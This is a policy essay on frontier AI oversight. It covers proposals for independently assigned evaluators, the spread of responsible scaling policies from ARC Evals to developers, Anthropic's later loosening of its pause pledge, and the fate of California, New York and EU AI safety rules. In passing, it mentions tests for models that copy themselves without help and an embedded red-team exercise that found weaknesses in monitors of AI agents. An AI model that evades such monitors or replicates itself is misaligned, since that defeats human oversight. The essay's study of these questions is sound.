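Kalkar and colleagues want to stop developers from choosing their evaluators. They compare the present market with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they didn't get the top rating. Under their proposal, the law would require developers to pay into a common fund. An administrator independent of developers and evaluators would choose an evaluator for each job and pay for completed stages of the work. A developer could object that the evaluator had a conflict of interest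 or lacked qualifications, but it could not pick the replacement. In the invented example above, a critical report would no longer cost the auditor $800,000, because the developer would not choose who got the next job.

Illinois's SB 315 already charges large developers for the state's costs in administering the Act, and lawmakers could extend that fee to pay for state-assigned auditors.

The proposal also covers disputes over access. Before testing began, the evaluator would list the evidence it needed, and an oversight body would check that the requests were proportionate. If the developer objected, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. An evaluator that still lacked important information could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

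The oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluator had examined, the overall result and its limitations. The state would see more than under SB 315, but the public might see less, because Illinois requires companies to publish a redacted copy of the whole report. Academics and campaigners who rely on public documents would then lose useful evidence.

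Kalkar and Chowdhury, who wrote the proposal with two other people, work at Humane Intelligence, which could win contracts from such a fund. But the credit rating example is a good reason to take the choice away from developers, whoever would benefit from the contracts.

A compulsory fee can still leave an industry with some influence. Kalkar and colleagues cite the fees that American drug companies have paid towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. Congress has to renew those fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. The agency needs the fees to pay its staff, so it can't easily ignore what companies want during those talks. An AI evaluation fund would be less exposed to this pressure if its fees had no expiry date.

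### Finding people to do the work

An independent administrator also needs several qualified evaluators to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues say the current pool is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. They want evaluations to cover both catastrophic risks and everyday harms in places such as schools and workplaces. That would bring in people with other kinds of expertise but also create more work for the few who understand frontier models. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so a developer might release six models between annual audits, or three between the assessments in the FRONTIER AI Act.

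Regulators have to hire from the same pool. Even METR struggles to find enough researchers, and few government agencies can match its salaries. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the oversight body from government salary caps. Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency will administer SB 315 and can charge developers for its costs, so it may find money easier to get than staff who can judge whether a redaction hides something important.

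The European Commission can appoint outside experts, but its rules on independence may count against many of the most experienced. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. For the four groups now working inside OpenAI, the Commission will have to consider those ties for at least a year after their agreements end. The regulation does not automatically exclude experts with such contracts. Rejecting them would turn away some of the people who know frontier models best, but appointing them would leave the Commission relying on evaluators who need developers' permission for their other work.

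## How outside proposals became company practice

A law can force a developer to accept an outsider's proposal. Without one, the proposal becomes practice only if developers choose to adopt it, which is true by definition of voluntary standards in any industry. The builders' case depends on the harder claims that a safety-motivated company has to adopt a practice first and that outsiders contribute little to its content.

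Frontier safety policies, which tie a developer's safeguards to what its models can do, are the best place to check how outside proposals became company practice. METR, which was called ARC Evals until December 2023, published its proposal for such policies within a week of Anthropic's first policy, so anyone can compare the two.

### From proposal to policy

In AXRP's podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes said that she, Paul Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk began thinking in late 2022 about what developers should commit to. They first considered asking for a safety case, an argument that a model is safe, which somebody would then review. They ended up with red lines, meaning capabilities at which a company promises in advance to stop scaling up its models. Barnes thought this idea came mostly from her group, though she said there had been some independent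 development.

Anthropic published its policy on September 19, 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its proposal. The idea had therefore reached the company through private conversations before it was public. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its approach. This is good evidence of outside influence, because a company gains little by crediting others with an idea it could have claimed.

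METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things a policy should cover: the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections in place, the tests for early warning signs, the response if protections fall behind, and a way for others to check that the company keeps its commitments. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the developer would have to stop users from getting that help and protect the model's weights from theft. It would not deploy the model, even internally, if it couldn't control users, and it would avoid developing more models with that ability until it could secure the weights.

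Anthropic (2023) kept this logic and promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. It added AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on US safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2 was at ASL-2. A later model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks involved in surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic developed the second test in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. It also promised to define the tests for each new level before training models at the level below.

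Outsiders therefore supplied the central promise and helped with one of the main tests, while Anthropic designed the system of levels. But Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, whom ARC Evals thanked for help with framing, both had personal ties to Anthropic's leaders. Someone with the same idea but without those connections might have waited much longer to be heard.

### The common standard that developers never adopted

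Barnes and her colleagues had wanted a stricter, common standard that specified which safeguards every developer needed in which situation. Barnes told AXRP that they gave this up because the companies' circumstances differed too much. Google, for example, already had teams and isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, so it could meet a demanding security rule more easily than OpenAI. A smaller company might find it easier to study a model's abilities closely than to set up comprehensive monitoring. A single rule would have needed a long list of exceptions or been far stricter than some companies' situations required.

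ARC Evals let each company choose its own red lines and hoped that outside pressure would tighten them over time. Common red lines were hard to draft, but the compromise also reflects the developers' power. ARC Evals learned from the companies which requirements would be burdensome, and it needed their consent for any of them. A legislature could have written exceptions into a common rule, or accepted that the rule would burden some companies more than others.

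Because companies chose what to promise, their promises were uneven. Barnes, who had been more involved with Anthropic's policy than with the others, thought it contained clear commitments to stop, while other companies were vaguer about when they would. She remembered OpenAI promising good security in its policy, but not promising to stop if its security fell short.

Some readers also worried that people would treat the compromise as a good substitute for regulation or an immediate pause, which led ARC Evals to edit its proposal in October 2023. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from the same month, argued instead that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy to offer, whereas responsible scaling policies were concrete and needed public support. The essay is right that a company can adopt a specific text more easily than a slogan. But developers are also more likely to adopt a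 proposal that lets them set their own limits, so the success of responsible scaling policies does not show that they were the best option available.

### Governments and the later adopters

Other developers adopted similar policies over the next 17 months, under various names.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| September 26, 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its proposal |
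| November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies make safety commitments at the Seoul summit |
| February 2025 | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish policies, in the month of the Paris summit |

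Governments were involved early. Anthropic wrote in its first policy that it had drawn on emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US as well as on ARC Evals' work. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Anthropic replied with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, in which it welcomed the government's support for the idea and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

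At the Seoul summit, leading AI organizations promised to meet this request by a deadline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records their agreement to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. More organizations had joined by February 2025.

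METR's list of published policies, which it began on February 8, 2025, includes eight companies, three that adopted policies early and five that published theirs that month. The five had nine months to act and published around the deadline, which strongly suggests that government pressure determined the timing. Google DeepMind published its policy four days before the Seoul summit, which also looks like a response to government pressure. OpenAI's policy is harder to attribute because it came after both Anthropic's policy and the Bletchley summit.

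This pressure was limited because no government could fine companies such as Mistral and Z.ai for breaking their promises. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK institute the agreed access. A safety framework is easier to deliver than model access because the company can write it alone and decide how much to promise.

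The builders' best evidence is the order in which developers adopted safety policies. ARC Evals was encouraging several developers to adopt one, but only Anthropic had a policy ready by September 2023. On a generous definition, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also safety-motivated. Apart from these three, no frontier developer published a policy until after it had promised governments that it would.

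But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did publish such policies, although few people would call them safety-motivated. To show that Anthropic's example was necessary, the builders would have to argue that without it governments wouldn't have asked for these policies, or companies would have refused. The first argument is doubtful, because British officials could have taken the idea directly from ARC Evals. The second is more plausible, because a company can more easily agree to a policy when a competitor has had one for months and is still releasing models. Anthropic probably made adoption faster, and Barnes's comparison suggests that it set a higher standard than other developers would have set on their own. There is much weaker evidence that such policies would never have existed without a safety-motivated company.

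### The long wait for embedded evaluators

In mid-2024, METR staff suggested in an online discussion that a METR employee could work inside a developer and observe its processes. METR couldn't promise thorough evaluations of every leading company at short notice, and an observer would take less of its time than a full evaluation. METR acknowledged that it was short of staff but thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

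No company took up the suggestion at the time. METR kept making the case for looking inside developers. In January 2025 it argued that testing models just before launch was not enough, because they can be dangerous before their release. That October it published a review of Anthropic's internal report on sabotage risks, working from outside the company. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The public pledges followed in September, more than two years after METR's suggestion.

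That delay is awkward for the builders, because Anthropic could have let in an observer at any time and, despite its concern for safety, did not do so quickly. METR's work in the meantime may have helped Anthropic learn that it could trust METR with confidential material. If so, part of the delay was spent building a relationship, which would have been even harder for an outsider with no access.

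METR's influence is also harder to establish here than with scaling policies. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Anthropic could therefore have borrowed the idea from another industry. The eventual practice also differed from METR's suggestion, which was for someone to watch. Anthropic admitted someone who tried to defeat its monitoring, and Altman later promised access like an employee's.

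The proposal therefore expanded as it was adopted, unlike ARC Evals' common standard, which shrank. The Hugging Face breach probably explains much of the difference. In 2023, developers were deciding how much to promise against dangers they expected later, but by September 2026 one of those dangers had occurred. The contracts that followed were narrower than the pledges, especially at OpenAI.

### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

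On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with a third version that no longer contained the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The pledge had already acquired exceptions. The table compares ARC Evals' proposal with what Anthropic promised to do if competitors were less careful.

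| Text | What it allowed because of competitors |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals' proposal, September 2023 | The developer could continue if others' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them. It had to tell its employees, board and government that its own scaling was no longer safe. |
| Anthropic's first version, September 2023 | Anthropic could loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading for imminent catastrophe, after consulting governments. |
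| Second version, October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. |
| Third version, as of July 2026 | Anthropic plans to delay if it has a highly capable model and a significant lead. It makes no unconditional promise to meet its own recommendations for the industry. |

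Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic admitted this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This argument deserves some weight, since ARC Evals had accepted a version of it from the start. But ARC Evals treated continuing as an exception that a developer would have to justify to its board and the authorities, whereas Anthropic made freedom to continue the default. Anthropic kept some of the earlier conditions by requiring its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees its mission, to approve a risk report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors are dangerous too. Even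 so, its attitude to competitors had changed a great deal since 2023, when it wrote that other companies' language models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

The new condition would also fail in a close race. Suppose three developers are about equally advanced and each has adopted Anthropic's rule. None has a significant lead, so the rule doesn't require any of them to stop, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic tries to address this with separate commitments that apply when it is confident that other developers are meeting its recommendations. It would need a way to check what they are doing, which outside evaluators with access to several companies could provide.

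Anthropic had also been changing when its rules applied. In 2023 the ASL-3 test for autonomy was success at half of a set of tasks. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that level of autonomy into a checkpoint. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, quotes the new threshold for AI research. A model would have to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or speed up AI progress so much that one year brought two years' growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better methods. Anthropic estimated normal growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was

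35 × 35 = 1,225,

or roughly a thousandfold increase in a year.

By July 2026 the threshold was a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities that plausibly came from automation. Replacing a whole research staff is a much higher bar than the earlier one of replacing a single junior member, though the two thresholds are not fully comparable because they trigger different safeguards and the 2026 policy covers misaligned models separately. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold. METR's estimate in November that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate suggests that the company may be close to the second part.

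### What outsiders could do about the changes

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside critique of the earlier changes, objects that in 2024 Anthropic made its planned safeguards vaguer, raised the maximum interval for some evaluations from three months to six, and promised little about outside testing. Its author wanted a policy that would still work if adopted by a company that didn't care about catastrophic risk, and thought Anthropic's version left too much to the judgment of its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. In the discussion that followed, an Anthropic employee defended the changes, and the author withdrew one accusation about an earlier test as mistaken. The author also came to accept that committing to specific safeguards years ahead could waste resources, but thought that flexible promises needed strong outside auditing.

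Critics objected again in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security requirements about a week before announcing that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. The requirements no longer covered theft by employees with access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Critics answered that a company shouldn't lower a requirement just before having to meet it, and that they couldn't tell how many employees the exception covered.

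The larger change in 2026 removed the kind of promise that Barnes had praised two years earlier, but it gave METR more to examine, because Anthropic now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. In those cases, reviewers see almost everything and can publicly criticize Anthropic's reasoning and conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

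METR reviewed part of the first such report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It used this access to challenge the company's conclusion about automated research. The new reports give outsiders better evidence about Anthropic's models, but they require the company to do less in response than the old pledge, which was a clear promise outsiders could hold it to.

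The Future of Life Institute publicly recorded the retreat, but Anthropic's overall score in the institute's index barely changed. The graders considered many other practices, and the new risk reports may have made up for some of the loss. Neither METR nor the institute could stop the change, because amendments to the policy require approval from Anthropic's board but from nobody outside the company's governance. Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 8.

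## Developers' support and the fate of bills, codes and pause calls

A legislature can impose a practice that companies would not adopt by choice, so a developer that dislikes a bill has to persuade politicians to stop it. The builders can still argue that outsiders' proposals succeed only when a major developer supports them. The table lists ten proposals since 2023 and what developers said about each, with a dash where there is no information.

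| Proposal | Author | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other developers | Changes made first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Did not endorse it | Altman criticized it, April 2023 | Elon Musk signed, months before announcing xAI | None | No pause |
| California SB 1047 | State senator Scott Wiener, with three advocacy groups | "Support if amended", July 23, 2024; benefits "likely outweigh" costs, August 21 | Opposed, August 21, 2024 | Google and Meta voiced concerns; Musk in favor, August 26 | Planned new division dropped, though the bill still created an oversight board; weaker legal standard | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
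| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Independent experts convened by the European Commission | Signed, summer 2025 | Had announced it would sign by August 11, 2025 | Google signed; Meta refused; xAI signed one chapter | Several drafts with industry comments | In use |
| California SB 53 | Wiener, with three advocacy groups | Endorsed, September 8, 2025 | Asked for an alternative way to comply, August 11, 2025; opposed | Meta opposed | No audits, lower fines | Signed September 29, 2025 |
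| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Chief executive did not sign | Chief executive did not sign | Z.ai's chief executive signed | None | No ban |
| New York RAISE Act | Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes | Welcomed it on signing, December 2025 | Welcomed it on signing, December 2025 | — | Lower fines | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois lawmakers | Raised concerns | — | — | Protection for proprietary information | Enacted July 2026 |
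| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | — | Endorsed | Endorsed | — | — | No legislation |
| California SB 813 | State senator Jerry McNerney | — | — | — | Legal benefit for certified developers removed | Signed September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | — | — | — | — | Signed September 2026 |

Developers' support seems at first to matter, since Anthropic gave some support to SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code, and none to the two failed proposals from the Future of Life Institute. SB 1047 and SB 53 are the best cases for finding out why, because the same senator wrote both bills and the same governor decided on them exactly a year apart.

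### What lawmakers cut from SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were outside groups, which his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* lists as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The first version would have made developers test their most powerful models before release and determine that each one "lacks hazardous capabilities", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

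By the summer the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would mainly have required developers to set up safety programs before training, then assess each model's risks and submit to outside audits. A new Division of Frontier Models would have overseen them.

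Anthropic (2024) told lawmakers on July 23 that it did not support this version of the bill but would if they made all the changes it listed. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate plan was. It had spent months on its own scaling policy and still found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product.

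Anthropic proposed that companies write their own plans and that the state punish them mainly for failing to publish a plan or lying about it. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider whether a poor plan had contributed. Anthropic called this last point the core of its proposal. It argued that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse.

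Wiener significantly amended the bill on August 15. Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reports that he removed the penalty for perjury and a planned new division. He also changed the legal standard for developers from providing "reasonable assurance" that their models wouldn't cause a catastrophe to taking reasonable care to prevent one. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who still opposed the bill, complained that the changes appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for academics and open-source developers.

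Six days later Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for. It believed the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but was "not certain of this". A year later, SB 53 included several of Anthropic's requests that Wiener had not met in 2024.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August changes | SB 53 in September 2025 |
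|---|---|---|
| Let companies decide what goes in their safety plans | Enforcement before harm narrowed, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Companies decide, and the state can fine them for breaking their own plans |
| Drop the new Division of Frontier Models | Division dropped, but some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency, which would also house a new Board of Frontier Models | No regulator of this kind |
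| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Deadline still too short for Anthropic | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Exclude contractors from whistleblower protections | Protections still too broad for Anthropic | Contractors excluded |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept | None |
| Make the quality of a company's plan count in court after a catastrophe | Included | None |

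SB 53 lacks the rule that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that if a law required only transparency, companies could publish very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 goes slightly further, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own plan. As in Illinois, though, this gives companies a reason to promise little.

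OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 on August 21, the same day as Anthropic's letter. It argued that the federal government should handle national security risks such as biological weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI hadn't criticized "a single provision of the bill". That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI objected to the role of state agencies, including the Board of Frontier Models that the amended bill would have created, but it proposed no amendment in its letter. Meta's state policy manager called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

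Softening a bill can win over a company that objects to particular clauses, as Anthropic did, but not one that objects to any state law on the subject.

### The reasons Newsom gave

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15, and Senator Scott Wiener's office gives the final Senate vote as 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His veto message, Newsom (2024), gives three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
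- It ignored how people used a model. A large model would have faced strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not it handled sensitive data or critical decisions.
- California should base its rules on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

OpenAI got the result it wanted, but Newsom publicly rejected its main argument. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted". OpenAI's lobbying may still have influenced him in private, but his message is no evidence that it did.

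Politicians from Newsom's own party, including former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. Eight California members of the US House of Representatives asked him on August 15 to veto it if it passed. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that lawmakers had improved the text but still saw "substantial problems" with it. Some of these politicians shared the industry's worry about innovation, so a veto to please them would still have resulted partly from industry opposition, but it would have depended less on any one developer's letter.

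Newsom's complaint about size can't have been decisive, because he signed SB 53, which has the same fault. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Business groups opposed it partly on the ground that a small company could build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's own expert group had warned against thresholds based on developer size.

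The two bills differed far more in what they required of developers. SB 1047 would have let the state fine a developer whose model caused serious harm, or imminently threatened public safety, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fine would be $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million per violation. This difference in burden explains Newsom's two decisions better than his remarks about model size do.

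His request for empirical analysis may also have been sincere. After the veto he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a working group, which reported in June 2025. When SB 53 reached him, he could say that experts he had chosen supported its general approach.

### How SB 53 shrank

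SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The California Governor's Office (2025) says the law also protects whistleblowers and provides for yearly recommendations on updating it. Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, and the first two had also sponsored SB 1047.

An official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), records that lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" after the committee had first approved it by 10 votes to 0. It lists more than a dozen changes, including these:

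- Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's technology department can now only recommend changes to the legislature.
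- They let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view and send the state confidential summaries.
- They excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Two of these cuts hurt outside evaluators directly. Without mandatory audits, evaluators still needed an invitation from a developer. And because the bill does not protect contractors, outside auditors and red-teamers who report a danger are not protected, according to the analysis. The working group had emphasized independent evaluation, so Wiener's office was only partly right to say that the bill enacted its recommendations. California enacted SB 813 a year later. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, presents it as a framework for independent assessment, but developers can ignore it.

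The analysis doesn't name the opponents who asked for each cut. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported on August 27 that Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry and trying to persuade Newsom. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thanked lawmakers for the improvements but still opposed the bill without further amendments. For instance, they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could punish them.

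In its August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI recommended that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The amended bill partly met this request by letting California's emergency services office accept federal rules that are at least as strict. The analysis mentions no such route for the EU code. Government Technology counts OpenAI and Meta among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents.

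The amended text of SB 53 is dated September 5, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Amodei had told the press SB 1047's tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date, whereas he thought SB 53 struck a good balance and could go even further.

### What the dates can separate

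If Anthropic's support caused SB 53 to become law, it must have won over someone with a decisive vote who was still undecided on September 7, before the endorsement. The legislature probably didn't need persuading, since the Senate had already passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0 and the legislature had comfortably passed the much stricter SB 1047 the year before. That leaves Newsom, who signed the bill three weeks after the endorsement. With Anthropic's support, he could tell critics that a leading developer found the law workable, but no public evidence shows that this changed his mind.

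Anthropic may simply have supported a bill that was going to pass. It waited until the final week of the legislative session, when the bill's prospects were clearer than in the spring. However, passage was not assured, because Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047. Anthropic had also written favorably, if cautiously, about SB 1047 while prominent Democrats were calling for a veto, which suggests that it doesn't only support bills it expects to succeed.

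OpenAI's later support for SB 53 fits this explanation better. In August 2026, nearly a year after the law passed, OpenAI asked California to add rules to it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a new strategy that OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws gradually become a national standard. In 2024 OpenAI had argued against SB 1047 by citing the danger of differing state laws. Its support came too late to help pass SB 53, but the law's existence and the Hugging Face breach may each have helped to change OpenAI's position.

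The dates best support the third explanation, that lawmakers softened the text until a developer could accept it. Anthropic sent its list of requested changes to SB 1047 in July, Wiener made many of them in August, and Anthropic moved from "support if amended" to cautious approval within a week. Some of the softening of SB 53 came much longer before Anthropic's endorsement. A July 12 letter from the business groups commented on the bill's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, an old request of Anthropic's, so Wiener had added it at least eight weeks before Anthropic endorsed the bill.

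Anthropic probably didn't ask for all of the last cuts, though. Shortly after lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, Anthropic said in its endorsement that regulators should be able to update the rules as needed. It also wanted companies to publish more detail about their tests. Lawmakers seem to have made at least some of the September changes for Newsom or for companies that never supported the bill.

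This suggests a simpler explanation, in which a bill with light requirements appeals to a governor and a developer independently. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalize practices it already followed, so the law would require little change from Anthropic and would oblige its rivals to adopt the same practices. Newsom could sign it with less fear of driving companies away. Anthropic's endorsement and Newsom's signature would then coincide even if the endorsement had no influence on him.

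Private records could largely settle whether Anthropic's support affected the bill. If Newsom's staff told Wiener in August that the governor would sign a bill without audits, Anthropic's endorsement came too late to matter. If they were still advising a veto on September 7 and changed their advice two days later, citing Anthropic, the endorsement probably helped. Messages between Wiener's office and Anthropic could show whether and when the company offered its support in return for particular changes.

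Developers can also claim to have contributed less directly, through voluntary safety policies that gave lawmakers a working model and made it hard for companies to call the idea impractical. Wiener defended SB 1047 as codifying commitments the largest companies had already made, and Anthropic said much the same about SB 53. But ARC Evals had first proposed such policies to the companies, so the idea came from outside, and developers adopted it before it became law.

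### Rules that took effect over a developer's objection

SB 53 became law although Meta and OpenAI opposed it, so no single developer had a veto. Meta and xAI also objected to the EU Code of Practice, which experts drafted to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the others as harmful to innovation.

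These refusals gained the companies less than refusing a purely voluntary standard would have. The AI Act applies to Meta and xAI whether or not they sign the code, and a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The code could survive Meta's objection because it had this legal backing. It is much less clear that it would have survived if every American developer had refused, since the European Commission would then have had to enforce the Act without an agreed method for following it. The code became the normal way to comply because several companies signed it, though none of them was indispensable.

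OpenAI also used its support for the code to argue against new rules elsewhere. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, quoted by PYMNTS, OpenAI wrote that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". Avoiding duplicate paperwork is a reasonable aim, but a developer can use its endorsement of one outside standard to resist another. Counting endorsements will therefore overstate how much a company wants outsiders to regulate it.

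New York's RAISE Act was stricter than California's SB 53 when the state legislature passed it in June 2025. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticized the bill that month as too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. She signed it in December, and Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

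The order of events again fits a softening of the bill better than a rescue by a developer. Legislators had passed the strict version without either company's endorsement, and the companies praised the bill when the governor signed it. The companies may have privately pressed Hochul for the changes. If so, they influenced the law's content more than whether New York had a law.

### Endorsements that led to no law

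SB 1047 was vetoed despite some support from frontier developers. Anthropic leaned in favor, writing that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, and Musk, whose company xAI was training frontier models, said on August 26, 2024, that California should probably pass it. Someone who thinks developers' support decides outcomes could reply that Anthropic's letter was too lukewarm to count, but nobody has said how much stronger the support would have to be.

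The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is a clearer case, because both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it and no legislation followed. This is weak evidence, since the letter dates from July 2026 and even a popular bill usually takes longer than four months to pass. Still, when the White House acted in September, it produced only a voluntary accord. A developer also risks little by endorsing a general letter that no legislature is about to vote on. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was a firmer commitment because the bill had a text, penalties and a good chance of passing.

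The two proposals from the Future of Life Institute had almost no support from developers, who kept training larger models after both. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. More than 30,000 people signed it. Altman said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

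These calls asked for much more than SB 53 or the RAISE Act did, which can explain both why developers stayed away and why governments did nothing. A government that stopped the training of frontier models would give up economic growth and perhaps a lead over China, and many politicians would refuse to do that even if every company in the country asked them to. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the calls failed because developers opposed them.

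Pause calls may also help other proposals without succeeding themselves. A governor who has heard demands for a ban may see a disclosure law as moderate. The campaigners would then have had some influence without any developer's support, but their call would still appear in the table above as a failure.

### What seven cases can prove

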